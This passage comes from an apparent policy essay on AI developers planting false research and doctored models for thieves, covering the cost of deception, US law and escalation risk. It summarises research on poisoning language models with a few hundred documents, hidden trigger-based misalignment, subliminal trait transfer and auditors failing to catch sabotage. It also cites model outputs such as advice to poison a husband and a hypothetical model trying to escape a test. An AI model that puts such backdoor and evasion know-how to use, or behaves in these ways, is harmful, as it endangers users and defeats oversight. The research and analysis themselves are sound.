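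An invented negative result might be a memo in which the developer claims to have spent four months on a promising idea and got nowhere. The deception works if the rival just carries on as before, as the German divisions near Calais did. The claim is also awkward to check, since few managers want to pay for an experiment that has apparently already failed at a stronger laboratory.

The harm is small if the rival was unlikely to try the idea. If the idea is worth $50 million to the rival, and there was only a 10% chance the rival would have pursued it, the false memo does $5 million of harm on average. The rival also learns from the memo that the developer took the idea seriously, and a suspicious reader may take that as a hint that the idea is worth trying. The developer's own researchers may also read the memo and drop a good idea.

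The third option can do the rival the most harm. Real methods sometimes fail at full size, so the failure would not look like sabotage. The developer may have a suitable method in its archive, abandoned after a disappointing large run, that it could present as a success. As with the nerve agent in Cassidy's papers, the danger is that the rival's researchers find a way to make the method work.

A false result also has to agree with everything else the intruder can read. A developer's insights are spread over code, documents and messages, so one false memo would need matching code, charts and conversations. Research notes contain many recommendations, and Subrahmanian, who developed WE-FORGE, told Scientific American that a document recommending a course of action would be much more complex to fake than a technical formula.

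Reading alone may not expose a careful fake. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 people with AI assistance had difficulty finding deliberate sabotage even with the full record of the research. But a rival can also test the research by running the experiment.

### How a small trial limits the loss

Suppose a rival steals a method that supposedly makes training much cheaper. A small trial costs $1 million and exposes the fake 80% of the time. If the trial misses it, the rival goes ahead with a full training run that costs $100 million and fails. Its expected loss is

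1 + 0.2 × 100 = $21 million.

Without the trial it would lose the whole $100 million. The result depends mainly on how often the trial misses the fake, and the price of the trial hardly matters.

| What the rival does | Chance that it completes the full run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs no trial | 100% | $100 million |
| Runs a $1 million trial that catches half of all fakes | 50% | $51 million |
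| Runs a $1 million trial that catches 80% | 20% | $21 million |
| Runs a $1 million trial that catches 95% | 5% | $6 million |
| Follows the 80% trial with a $10 million run that catches 90% of what is left | 2% | $5 million |
| Runs the 80% trial, then abandons any failing full run a fifth of the way through | None | $5 million |

The last two rows are closest to what a competent laboratory would do. It would scale up its experiments in stages, compare each result with the prediction from the smaller ones, and stop a large run that was going badly. A fake designed to fail only at full size would pass the intermediate run more often than the table assumes, but would still have trouble passing the last check.

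The developer's gain also depends on whether the rival tries the method. A busy laboratory with ideas of its own might test three in ten of the methods it steals, which would reduce the expected loss from $21 million to $6.3 million.

The developer has to weigh this against the value of the feed material, the genuine results it gives away to make the false one credible. Suppose it passes on three genuine improvements, and each saves the rival $10 million on its next large run after a $1 million trial. Even if the rival tests everything and never uses the improvements again, it gains $27 million from the true results and loses $21 million to the false one. The rival ends up $6 million ahead, so the fourth condition fails on the developer's own figures.

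The harm may exceed the money lost. A failed run can occupy a rival's largest computer for months, and if computing power is scarcer than cash, the delay may matter more than the expense. The rival may also come to distrust sound methods, or blame its own engineers, as the CIA hoped Iran would. These effects could still make the deception worthwhile, but the developer could not measure them from outside.

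### When AI agents do the checking

Testing a stolen method used to require skilled people to read the notes, fill in what was missing and write the code. AI agents can now do much of this. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent that learned to reproduce results from 100 papers on machine learning and AI for science. In each of 310 tasks, it had to recreate a figure without seeing the original, with limited time and computing. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests agents on the claims of machine learning papers.

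Agents save wages but not computing power, so suppose they reduce the cost of the small trial from $1 million to $300,000. With one trial, the expected loss falls only from $21 million to $20.3 million. The rival benefits much more if it uses agents to run several different trials. If four further trials each have a 50% chance of exposing a fake that the earlier ones missed, a fake passes all five only 1.25% of the time, and the expected loss falls to about $1.7 million.

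This works only if the extra trials can reveal the flaw, and a hundred small experiments may all miss a problem that appears only in a very large model. Cheap agents are therefore most useful against altered settings and invented negative results, which a rival could routinely retest.

Agents also make mistakes. According to *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, frontier agents are good at the engineering but struggle with many of the scientific parts of replication. Suppose a rival steals ten methods, one of them false, and its agents fail to reproduce the false one 80% of the time and a genuine one 30% of the time. If the rival discards every method its agents fail to reproduce, it will discard 3.5 methods on average, 2.7 of them genuine.

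The developer could also use agents to write the code, logs and charts that a false result needs to look real, which would have taken a team of researchers weeks to invent. So agents make both forging and checking less work, but the rival can also test the forged method by training a model with it, and a bad method won't produce a good model however convincing its records are.

### Planted training data

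A rival might also steal a developer's training text and train its own model on it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that very few planted documents can affect a model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their planted documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. At every model size, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

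For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The effect depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the total, so a rival could not count on diluting them by mixing the stolen text with its own. But a filter that removed 60% of the documents would leave 100, which was too few in these experiments. Further training on clean text also gradually made the trigger less reliable in a related test.

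The finding is alarming for anyone who trains on text from the internet, but it is much less useful to a developer who wants to harm a thief. The models behaved normally unless they met the phrase, so the developer would again need a way to supply it. The rival would also have a training set that was 99.9998% genuine. Making its model worse in general, which Souly and colleagues did not test, would probably take far more bad data, and the rival would be more likely to notice that.

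*Making Theft Useless* takes this more destructive approach by seeding a knowledge graph with false facts that only a key holder can filter out. A system using the stolen graph without the key answered only about 5% of questions correctly. The owner's answers did not change, though they took at most 14% longer. Automatic detectors caught fewer than 5% of the false facts. More thorough attempts to clean the graph left about 80% of the false facts in place and raised the thief's accuracy to only 17.7%.

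Those results are impressive, but the researchers assume that the thief has no experts who can check the facts. They argue that a thief with such experts could build its own graph and would have no reason to steal one. That may be true of a small firm, but a state or a large laboratory often steals to save time, and checking a fact is usually quicker than discovering it. Such a thief could check a sample, learn which kinds of fact were unreliable and use the rest with care.

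A developer could tag false documents in its training data in the same way and remove them before each of its own runs, but the key would again be the weak point.

### Bait that nobody uses

An intruder who has been in the network for months can learn a lot about a file from the activity around it, without opening it. Engineers test a developer's best model and complain about its faults, managers argue over its release date, and the scheduling system assigns it hundreds of expensive chips. If a model described as the company's most advanced has no test results, complaints or computing time, the intruder has good reason to doubt it.

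The same goes for false research. A real method that cut the cost of training by a third would change how the company trains its next models. If a memo dated March describes such a method but the training runs in April and May still use the old one, the logs are inconsistent with the memo. An intruder can have an AI model compare thousands of messages with the job records and list every project that people describe but never run.

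The developer could make the bait look busy by scheduling jobs that load the decoy model, or by asking a few researchers to discuss the false method. MI5 could support an agent's story by sending him to look at a factory, but a convincing decoy of a flagship model might need millions of dollars of computing time. Everyone involved could also reveal the deception.

Secrecy is an easier way to explain why a false project has left little evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that developers divide sensitive research into closed compartments, each with its own code name and list of authorised people. In a company that already works like this, an intruder would expect to find little about a secret project in the general chat channels. A false project in its own compartment would then need only a handful of participants. The developer would still have to account for the project's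 computing time, since training a large model leaves traces in budgets and power use even when the project has a code name.

### What developers and analysts have proposed

There is no public case of an AI developer or a government leaving decoy weights or false AI research for an intruder. That proves little about what they do in secret, since a successful operation would remain unknown. But there is little sign of the practice in published advice either. The America First Policy Institute lists altered outputs and data poisoning among the strategies companies have used, but against distillers rather than intruders.

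The nearest proposal comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who define five levels of security for research secrets. The fourth is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and it includes "deliberate misinformation", meaning unique, slightly altered versions of training recipes, settings or internal documents. If one turns up outside the company, the alteration shows which person, group or compartment it came from. Because the versions only have to be recognisable, the developer can keep the changes too small to mislead its own staff, but such small changes wouldn't harm a thief either.

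## What could go wrong if a rival builds on doctored AI

A flaw serious enough to hurt a thief can also hurt people who stole nothing. That would break the fifth condition, that the harm stays with the rival. AI makes this condition unusually hard to meet. The faulty vacuum pump at Natanz could fail in only one plant. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, use the model to train others, and put it to work in places the developer never thought of. The model may also go wrong in ways the developer never intended.

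### From insecure code to murder advice

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, found this last problem by accident in work published in 2025. They were fine-tuning GPT-4o, or training the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that had a security hole but was not labelled as unsafe. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also began to praise the Nazis. When the researchers told it, "I've had enough of my husband," it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

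The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment, because training the model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in general. The effect was weaker in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code.

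A developer who wanted a stolen model to write subtly vulnerable software might train it on examples much like these. In Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute says that emergent misalignment rarely happens by accident, because training on harmless data almost never causes it. But he adds that fine-tuning a model for a malicious purpose, such as hacking, could unintentionally cause other kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who planted a flaw would run that risk.

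Choosing a different flaw may not help. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that OpenAI had repeated the experiment with wrong advice in eight fields, including mathematics, science and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Subtle errors, the kind a saboteur would have to use, had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

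The OpenAI team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from the text it first trains on. When it is later trained to give bad answers, becoming more like a malicious character is an easy way to improve, but that character also behaves badly in other situations. The team supports this explanation with a pattern of internal activity it named the "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

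A developer could look for a training method that teaches only the intended fault. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules on a model learning to give risky financial advice. No schedule made the model behave clearly better on other questions while teaching the bad advice equally well. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who had found that training produces general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment.

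### Faults that only seem contained

Mixing the bad examples with good ones looks like a more promising way to contain a fault. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on a mix of narrowly harmful advice and ordinary chat data. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%.

But a model that does well on ordinary tests may still have the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. When someone wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, however, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

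The team found the same thing with insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When instructed to answer in the format of a piece of code, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, and still did so 22.3% of the time when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good examples afterwards did not remove the effect either. A developer who dilutes a flaw may end up with a hidden trigger that nobody designed and that an ordinary customer could set off by accident, for example by mentioning fish.

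Testing the flawed model before leaving it out for a thief would give limited reassurance. Suppose the developer asks it 1,000 ordinary questions and gets no malicious answers. If the true rate of malicious answers were 0.3%, the developer would get this result only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so it can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if the rival's model answers 10 million questions a day, a rate slightly below 0.3% would still mean nearly 30,000 malicious answers a day. The test also covers only the kinds of question the developer thought to ask.

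There is a good case that these dangers are more manageable than they sound. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed that the spread of the fault is partly predictable before training. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal activity. The closer it was, the worse the model's answers became, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for a single question are probably less accurate. Rewriting the same bad examples in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut the misalignment by about half.

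A careful developer could choose a fault whose effects should lie far from, say, medical questions, and check that prediction, but it could not check what happens after the rival retrains the model on its own data. Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to details that seem trivial. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. This is a reason to doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as the early reports suggested, but it doesn't help a developer predict how a flawed model will behave once a rival has it.

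### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A planted fault may also spread to other models trained on the doctored model's output. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, by instruction or fine-tuning. The teacher then wrote unrelated material, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any references to the trait. A student model trained on what was left came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, through numbers, code or written reasoning.

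van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers for each trait. The effect was strong in Qwen, a Chinese model. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, it named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Google's Gemma showed a weaker effect and the French model Ministral almost none. A statistical test on the lists from a panda-loving teacher could hardly tell them from ordinary ones, so a rival that inspected such data would probably find nothing wrong.

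The main limit is that the teacher and student usually have to be versions of the same model. Cloud's team explained this mathematically. If the two start from the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any subject, also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to a single direction in a model's internal activity. A direction taken from one model was little help in predicting what a different model wrote.

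*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer of a preference from teacher to student, even between small models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students acquired the preference more strongly than any comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. When they came from two different families of models, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

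Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and it mostly vanished when they changed the model's standing instructions. Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the weights, but in a model of only 160 million parameters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, passed misalignment between copies of larger models using harmless prompts, even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it.

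Subliminal learning is probably a minor worry when a distiller trains its own, different model on altered answers. It matters more if a rival steals flawed weights and uses that model to write training data for its successor, since the two would share a starting point. The successor could inherit the fault even after the rival had deleted the stolen file. The developer's own products would also be at risk if it made the decoy by retraining one of its models, because text written by the decoy could affect those closely related models more than unrelated ones.

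A rival that suspects subliminal learning has some defences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identifies and blocks the transfer without harming the student's performance. Askin and colleagues found that training on good data, or learning from a well-behaved teacher, restores alignment. But a rival has to know it needs these defences, and so does everyone who later builds on its models.

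### Where a stolen model may end up

The Soviet ministries that asked for a chip mostly meant to use it themselves, but a Chinese AI company is more likely to publish what it builds. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* warns that openly released copies of American models may lack the original safeguards. These copies could also contain any flaws the American developer had planted.

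If the rival releases a doctored model, most of the harm could fall on people outside the company, some of them probably in the developer's own country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model leaves an exploitable hole in one in every 10,000 programs it writes. The rival's own engineers use it to write 100,000 programs and get 10 holes. After the release, outsiders use it to write 5 million programs and get 500. Criminals can exploit those holes as easily as the developer's government can.

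A hospital might use the model to summarise patients' records, or an electricity company might use it to write the software that balances its grid. There is no public record of a doctored model reaching either, but general-purpose components are used in similarly critical settings. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners, DNA sequencers and air-traffic radar systems among the uses of the company's chips.

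Once the model is public, the developer cannot recall it. The developer could warn a hospital using it, but that would expose the operation and perhaps make the developer legally liable. Staying silent would leave patients at risk from a fault the developer knows about.

A flaw that does the rival much harm is one that its tests miss, and that kind of flaw also reaches customers. This weakens the defence that the rival will test the model before selling it and that the developer can choose a flaw that matters only to the rival.

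### False safety research

A rival might also steal research on controlling AI systems, and the developer could be tempted to doctor that as well. Suppose the developer plants a memo claiming that a few hundred good examples are enough to make a misaligned model safe. The memo would be easy to believe because it resembles a genuine result. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment they could measure in a model trained on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that certain cues could still trigger misalignment after training on 10,000 good examples. A rival that trusted the memo might release a powerful system with a fault it believed it had fixed.

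The harm from an uncontrolled system would spread beyond the rival's borders. False safety research also seems to offer the developer little benefit, because it doesn't slow the rival down and might even save it the time it would have spent on better precautions. Planting it seems like the easiest kind of deception to rule out, but it can be hard to separate from other kinds in practice. A doctored training recipe meant only to waste computing power could also change how often the resulting model cheats or ignores instructions.

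### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists see sabotage as a way to prevent a dangerous race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) Their argument runs as follows:

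1. A state that hurries to build superintelligence may lose control of it, which endangers every other state.
2. If the state does keep control, it may be able to dominate the others, which also threatens their survival.
3. The others therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and sabotage is relatively easy. They could covertly degrade its training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres.
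4. Since every state can expect this, none will attempt an outright bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They want governments to keep it stable by making clear which acts would bring which response, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside the centres.

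*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) places "model poisoning" between cyberattacks and the destruction of data centres on the ladder of escalation. It allows that the threat alone might restrain states, but also that they might escalate. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney were more sceptical in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and a saboteur can't be sure of stopping it for long. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds and signalling intent among problems with no neat technical solution.

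Even if the theory is sound, it gives little support to hidden flaws, because a threat can deter only people who know about it. If the rival doesn't know that its model is flawed, it has no reason to change course, and if the developer reveals the flaw, the rival can look for it and remove it. A government could announce in general terms that some of what its rivals steal has been altered. That might discourage theft, but by the same calculation as in the Farewell case, a rival with an easy test is better off checking what it stole than giving it up.

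Decoys could make this kind of deterrence more dangerous, because it depends on states judging each other's progress correctly. A false memo about a breakthrough might spur on the rival's researchers, as Operation Shocker may have done with Soviet chemists, but it could also alarm their government. If that government believes the developer is months from superintelligence, it may attack a data centre instead of copying the supposed discovery.

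### A flaw discovered in a weapon

Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Suppose military engineers find a planted flaw in such a system and trace it to a model stolen from an American company. Even if the company only meant to waste a competitor's money, the engineers can't know that, and their government has to consider whether the flaw was meant to disable its defences before an attack.

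If the government had thought there was a 5% chance that an attack was coming, and that such a flaw was four times as likely to turn up if one was than if one wasn't, the discovery would raise its estimate to about 17%. It would also have to assume there were other flaws it had not found, perhaps in systems it would need within days. It might simply replace the software in a quiet year, but during a crisis over Taiwan it might feel pressure to act while its weapons still worked.

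Past sabotage gives some reason for calm. Iran publicly complained of "manipulated" equipment at Natanz, but there is no sign that it treated the pumps as an act of war. A government that has stolen a faulty model may also be too embarrassed to complain, and secrecy lets both sides pretend nothing happened. But the pumps were for making nuclear fuel, whereas a rival might rely on a stolen model to detect missiles. If Thomas Reed's story about the Siberian pipeline is right, the sabotage briefly alarmed America's own air defence staff, because the officials who knew about it hadn't told them.

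### The suspicion over Nvidia's H20 chips

Suspicion can do damage even if no flaw exists. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, and to hand over documents. The United States had just reversed a ban on selling the chip to China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* reports that the regulator said Nvidia's chips had "serious security issues".

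The regulator published no proof. Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned about an American proposal to put tracking functions in advanced chips sold abroad. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. In a longer statement, the company argued that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", because hackers would find it and customers would stop trusting American technology. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

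Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, since it wants to sell chips in China and would rather not build trackers into them. Its denial is also almost impossible to prove, because a secret function could be hidden among a chip's billions of components.

Reuters said the summons cast doubt on Nvidia's sales prospects in China, and in August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. It is hard to say how much of this was due to real fear, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare is a convenient way to encourage them. But the case shows how little evidence a government needs if it already has a reason to be suspicious, since a proposal about chips was enough in 2025. The American agencies' public advice to alter answers gives foreign customers at least as much reason to wonder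 about American models.

### Warnings and inspections

The same distrust could spread to the few subjects on which rivals need to believe each other. Suppose an American developer finds that a popular training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, and warns laboratories everywhere to stop using it. If American developers are known for planting false research, a Chinese laboratory may suspect the warning is a trick to make it abandon a good method. That suspicion would be reasonable, because falsely reporting that a method is flawed is one of the easier deceptions a developer can attempt.

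Some findings can survive distrust because others can check them. Teams in several countries have reproduced emergent misalignment and subliminal learning on models that anyone can download, so a reader in Beijing doesn't have to trust Truthful AI. Warnings about incidents are easier to doubt, and the most urgent warnings are often of this kind. If a company reports that its unreleased model tried to escape from a test, outsiders can't repeat the test without the model.

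Decoys would also weaken agreements on inspection. Inspectors who visit a data centre need to know that the model they see is the one its owner really uses. A developer that has learned to disguise its best model as a failed experiment could show inspectors the same disguise, and other governments would know this. Using decoys therefore conflicts with the openness that Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence requires.

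There may be little trust to lose, since American and Chinese laboratories already suspect one another and the distillers used false names long before any agency recommended altered answers. Still, even Just Security's article, which calls for sanctions on three Chinese AI companies, asks for an exemption so that talks on AI safety can continue. A government that uses deception could similarly promise never to falsify safety findings or incident reports. Its rivals would have to trust it to keep that promise, but it could at least punish officials who broke it.

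### Slowing a reckless rival

The case for running these risks is that the rival may be more dangerous if left alone. If it is careless about safety, each month of delay gives more careful developers time to find better methods. Theft can also be dangerous in itself, because copies may lack the original's safeguards. Just Security's article also says that defences such as banning accounts don't change the incentives, because copying has almost no downside for a company that gets away with it. Bad experiences with stolen models would at least add a downside.

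An invented example shows how much depends on side effects. Suppose a reckless rival has a 30% chance of being first to build a very powerful system, and a careful developer has the other 70%. The chance of a disaster is 20% if the rival is first and 10% if the developer is. The overall risk is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%.

If deception cuts the rival's chance of being first to 25%, the overall risk of disaster falls to 12.5%. But if the doctored material also makes the rival's system harder to control, and raises the chance of disaster when the rival is first from 20% to 23%, the overall risk is 13.25%, slightly worse than if the developer had done nothing. Even an increase of two percentage points, to 22%, would cancel the benefit of the delay. Nobody could measure a change that small, so the argument for slowing a reckless rival is sound only for deceptions that are very unlikely to affect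 the safety of what the rival finally builds.

Deceptions that fail before there is a product are safer. If a false training method ruins a large run, the rival loses money and time, but the model never reaches users such as hospitals. A decoy that only wastes an intruder's time is safer still. A flaw planted in a working model is among the most dangerous deceptions, because it does its damage only after people have begun to rely on the model. False safety research is equally dangerous, since its effects may appear only when a system is already out of control.

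Doctored technology carries some risk even if it only wastes a rival's effort. A laboratory that has lost three months and $100 million may try to catch up by testing its next model less thoroughly, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear a hurried project more than a slow one. The laboratory might instead become more cautious, and there is no evidence on which reaction is more likely. Open pressure has the advantage that it can be withdrawn. A Just Security article recommends clear conditions for lifting each sanction, so that a rival that stops copying gets relief. A developer can't offer to remove a flaw from a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

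## Who may run such an operation, and what must be disclosed

A developer that plants a flaw in technology puts strangers who may later rely on it at risk, and the law limits who may do so. In the United States, a company has wide freedom to keep false files on its own machines, but much less once its code runs on someone else's. Secretly harming a foreign rival is mostly work for a government. The company may also be legally required to report the breach, which could alert the intruder.

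### On the company's own network

No federal law prohibits a company from storing fictitious research or running a server meant only to be attacked, so ordinary canaries and honeypots raise few legal problems. Recording an intruder's activity could in principle violate the Wiretap Act, which restricts the interception of communications. But the act lets a network's operator monitor traffic to protect its property, and since 2001 it has also let government investigators monitor an intruder if the network's owner agrees.

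The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly allowed companies to take "defensive measures" on their own systems. It excluded measures that destroy, disable or substantially harm a system belonging to someone who has not consented. The act was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress extended it for short periods, so a company should check whether it is still in force.

### Code that runs on the thief's machine

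The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information from it. The act also makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. It has no exception for victims who retaliate, and it covers many computers abroad.

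NVIDIA's canary, the model file that looks up an internet hostname when somebody loads it, is a hard case. The company's better argument is that the canary reveals little more than an internet address and harms nothing. It can also argue that it never accessed the thief's computer, because the thief copied the file and ran it, but people who email malware also rely on the victim to open the attachment, and nobody thinks that excuses them. Prosecutors have shown little interest in such cases, but no court seems to have settled the question.

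A doctored model is riskier. The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and a planted flaw that corrupts the thief's work could fit that definition. It is unclear whether leaving a file where a thief will find it counts as "transmission". A false memo is much safer under this law because it contains no code.

Representative Tom Graves tried to change the law with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, but it died in committee both times. One part would have protected code that reports a thief's location, if the code started on the defender's computer, destroyed no data and did not stop the thief's machine from working. The more controversial part would have let victims enter an attacker's computer, after notifying the FBI, to identify the attacker or delete their own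 stolen files. Critics objected that attackers often work through innocent people's computers, as Stoll's intruder did through LBL's.

A later Senate bill, from 2021, would have required only a study of whether companies should be allowed to respond to attacks. A House bill from 2025 would have revived letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers, for use against cybercriminals. Neither had become law by the end of 2025. Even Graves's bills would not have protected someone who planted a flaw meant to wreck a rival's system.

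### Injured strangers and exported secrets

If a doctored model injures a hospital patient, the patient might sue the developer for negligence. The developer would reply that it never sold the model and that the thief's crime relieved it of responsibility. That defense is usually strong, but here the developer wanted the thief to take the model and use it. American courts have also long refused to let owners protect property with dangerous traps. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a $30,000 award to a trespasser wounded by a spring-loaded shotgun in an empty farmhouse. A patient who had stolen nothing would be a more sympathetic plaintiff than that trespasser.

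No court appears to have decided such a case about planted software. The patient would first have to discover where the model came from. If a government agency had taken part, it could ask the court to exclude the evidence as a state secret. The law that allows negligence suits against the United States also does not cover claims that arise abroad.

Giving a foreign service real technology as feed material may count as exporting it. The Commerce Department's export rules cover unpublished technology and software as well as goods. In January 2025 the department put Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, on its Entity List, so American firms need a licence to send it anything those rules cover. A developer whose files are stolen has not exported them, but one that knows Zhipu is reading its files and chooses a genuine training method for it to read comes close to exporting that method. Altering a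 few numbers would not help if the rest of the document was still controlled technology.

Published research falls outside these export rules, so it is legally the safest material to feed a rival, but the rival will have little trust in a source that supplies what anyone can read. Exports by or for US government agencies can also qualify for exemptions, though even the CIA had an official clear Merlin's plans for export before it delivered them to Iran. A developer that knowingly gives away a trade secret might find it harder to sue over the theft, because it has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.

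### When the government takes part

The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by US agencies. It is less clear whether a company acting at an agency's request shares the exemption, and a careful company would want a written answer before planting anything.

The agency may itself need the President's approval if the operation is a covert action, which is roughly one meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The President must find that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), the finding generally has to be in writing and reach the congressional intelligence committees before the operation starts,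 and the rule covers cyber capabilities used for covert action. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress.

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* also requires a finding to specify whether an outside party, such as an AI developer that is not working as a government contractor, will play a significant part. A finding cannot authorise anything that would violate a federal statute, so the President could not use one to set aside the export rules.

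Some deceptions don't need a presidential finding. The definition of covert action in the U.S. Code (2009), which is still law under a different section number, excludes "traditional counterintelligence activities" and traditional law enforcement. Feeding a spy false papers to learn who employs him, as the FBI did in Operation Shocker, fits that exclusion fairly well. Ruining a foreign company's next AI model looks much more like influencing economic conditions abroad, which the definition covers. An operation that began as counterintelligence could become covert action without anyone noticing that it now needed a president's signature.

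The Congressional Research Service explains in its 2023 edition that the intelligence committees must be told about any significant anticipated intelligence activity, whether or not it is covert action. Military operations are a partial exception. According to a companion paper from the Service on definitions, the armed forces can run operations that resemble covert action but class them as traditional military activities, which are overseen differently.

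The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States, so it would be mainly responsible for handling an intruder in a Californian network. The CIA has no police powers or internal security role at home, but it normally carries out covert action abroad. A feeding operation would take place both at home and abroad, so the two agencies would have to share it, as they did in the Farewell operation. The law also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. False research that leaked to American newspapers by accident would not break that rule, but a false public announcement might.

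### Asking a company, or compelling it

An agency will usually start by asking the developer to cooperate. The agency may know who the intruder is, which gives the developer a reason to agree. But the developer may hesitate because it will bear most of the blame if a customer gets hurt.

The government has a weaker legal basis for forcing a company to help with the deception. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it can require communications companies to help it collect a target's messages, but writing false messages goes far beyond that. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law, requiring Apple to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, partly because it said that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. The FBI then got into the phone another way and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

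The Defense Production Act lets the President require a company to fill government orders before its other orders. The Act might cover an order for a working model, but using it to make a company sabotage a model and leave it for thieves would be novel, and the company would have good grounds to challenge the order.

### The securities rule

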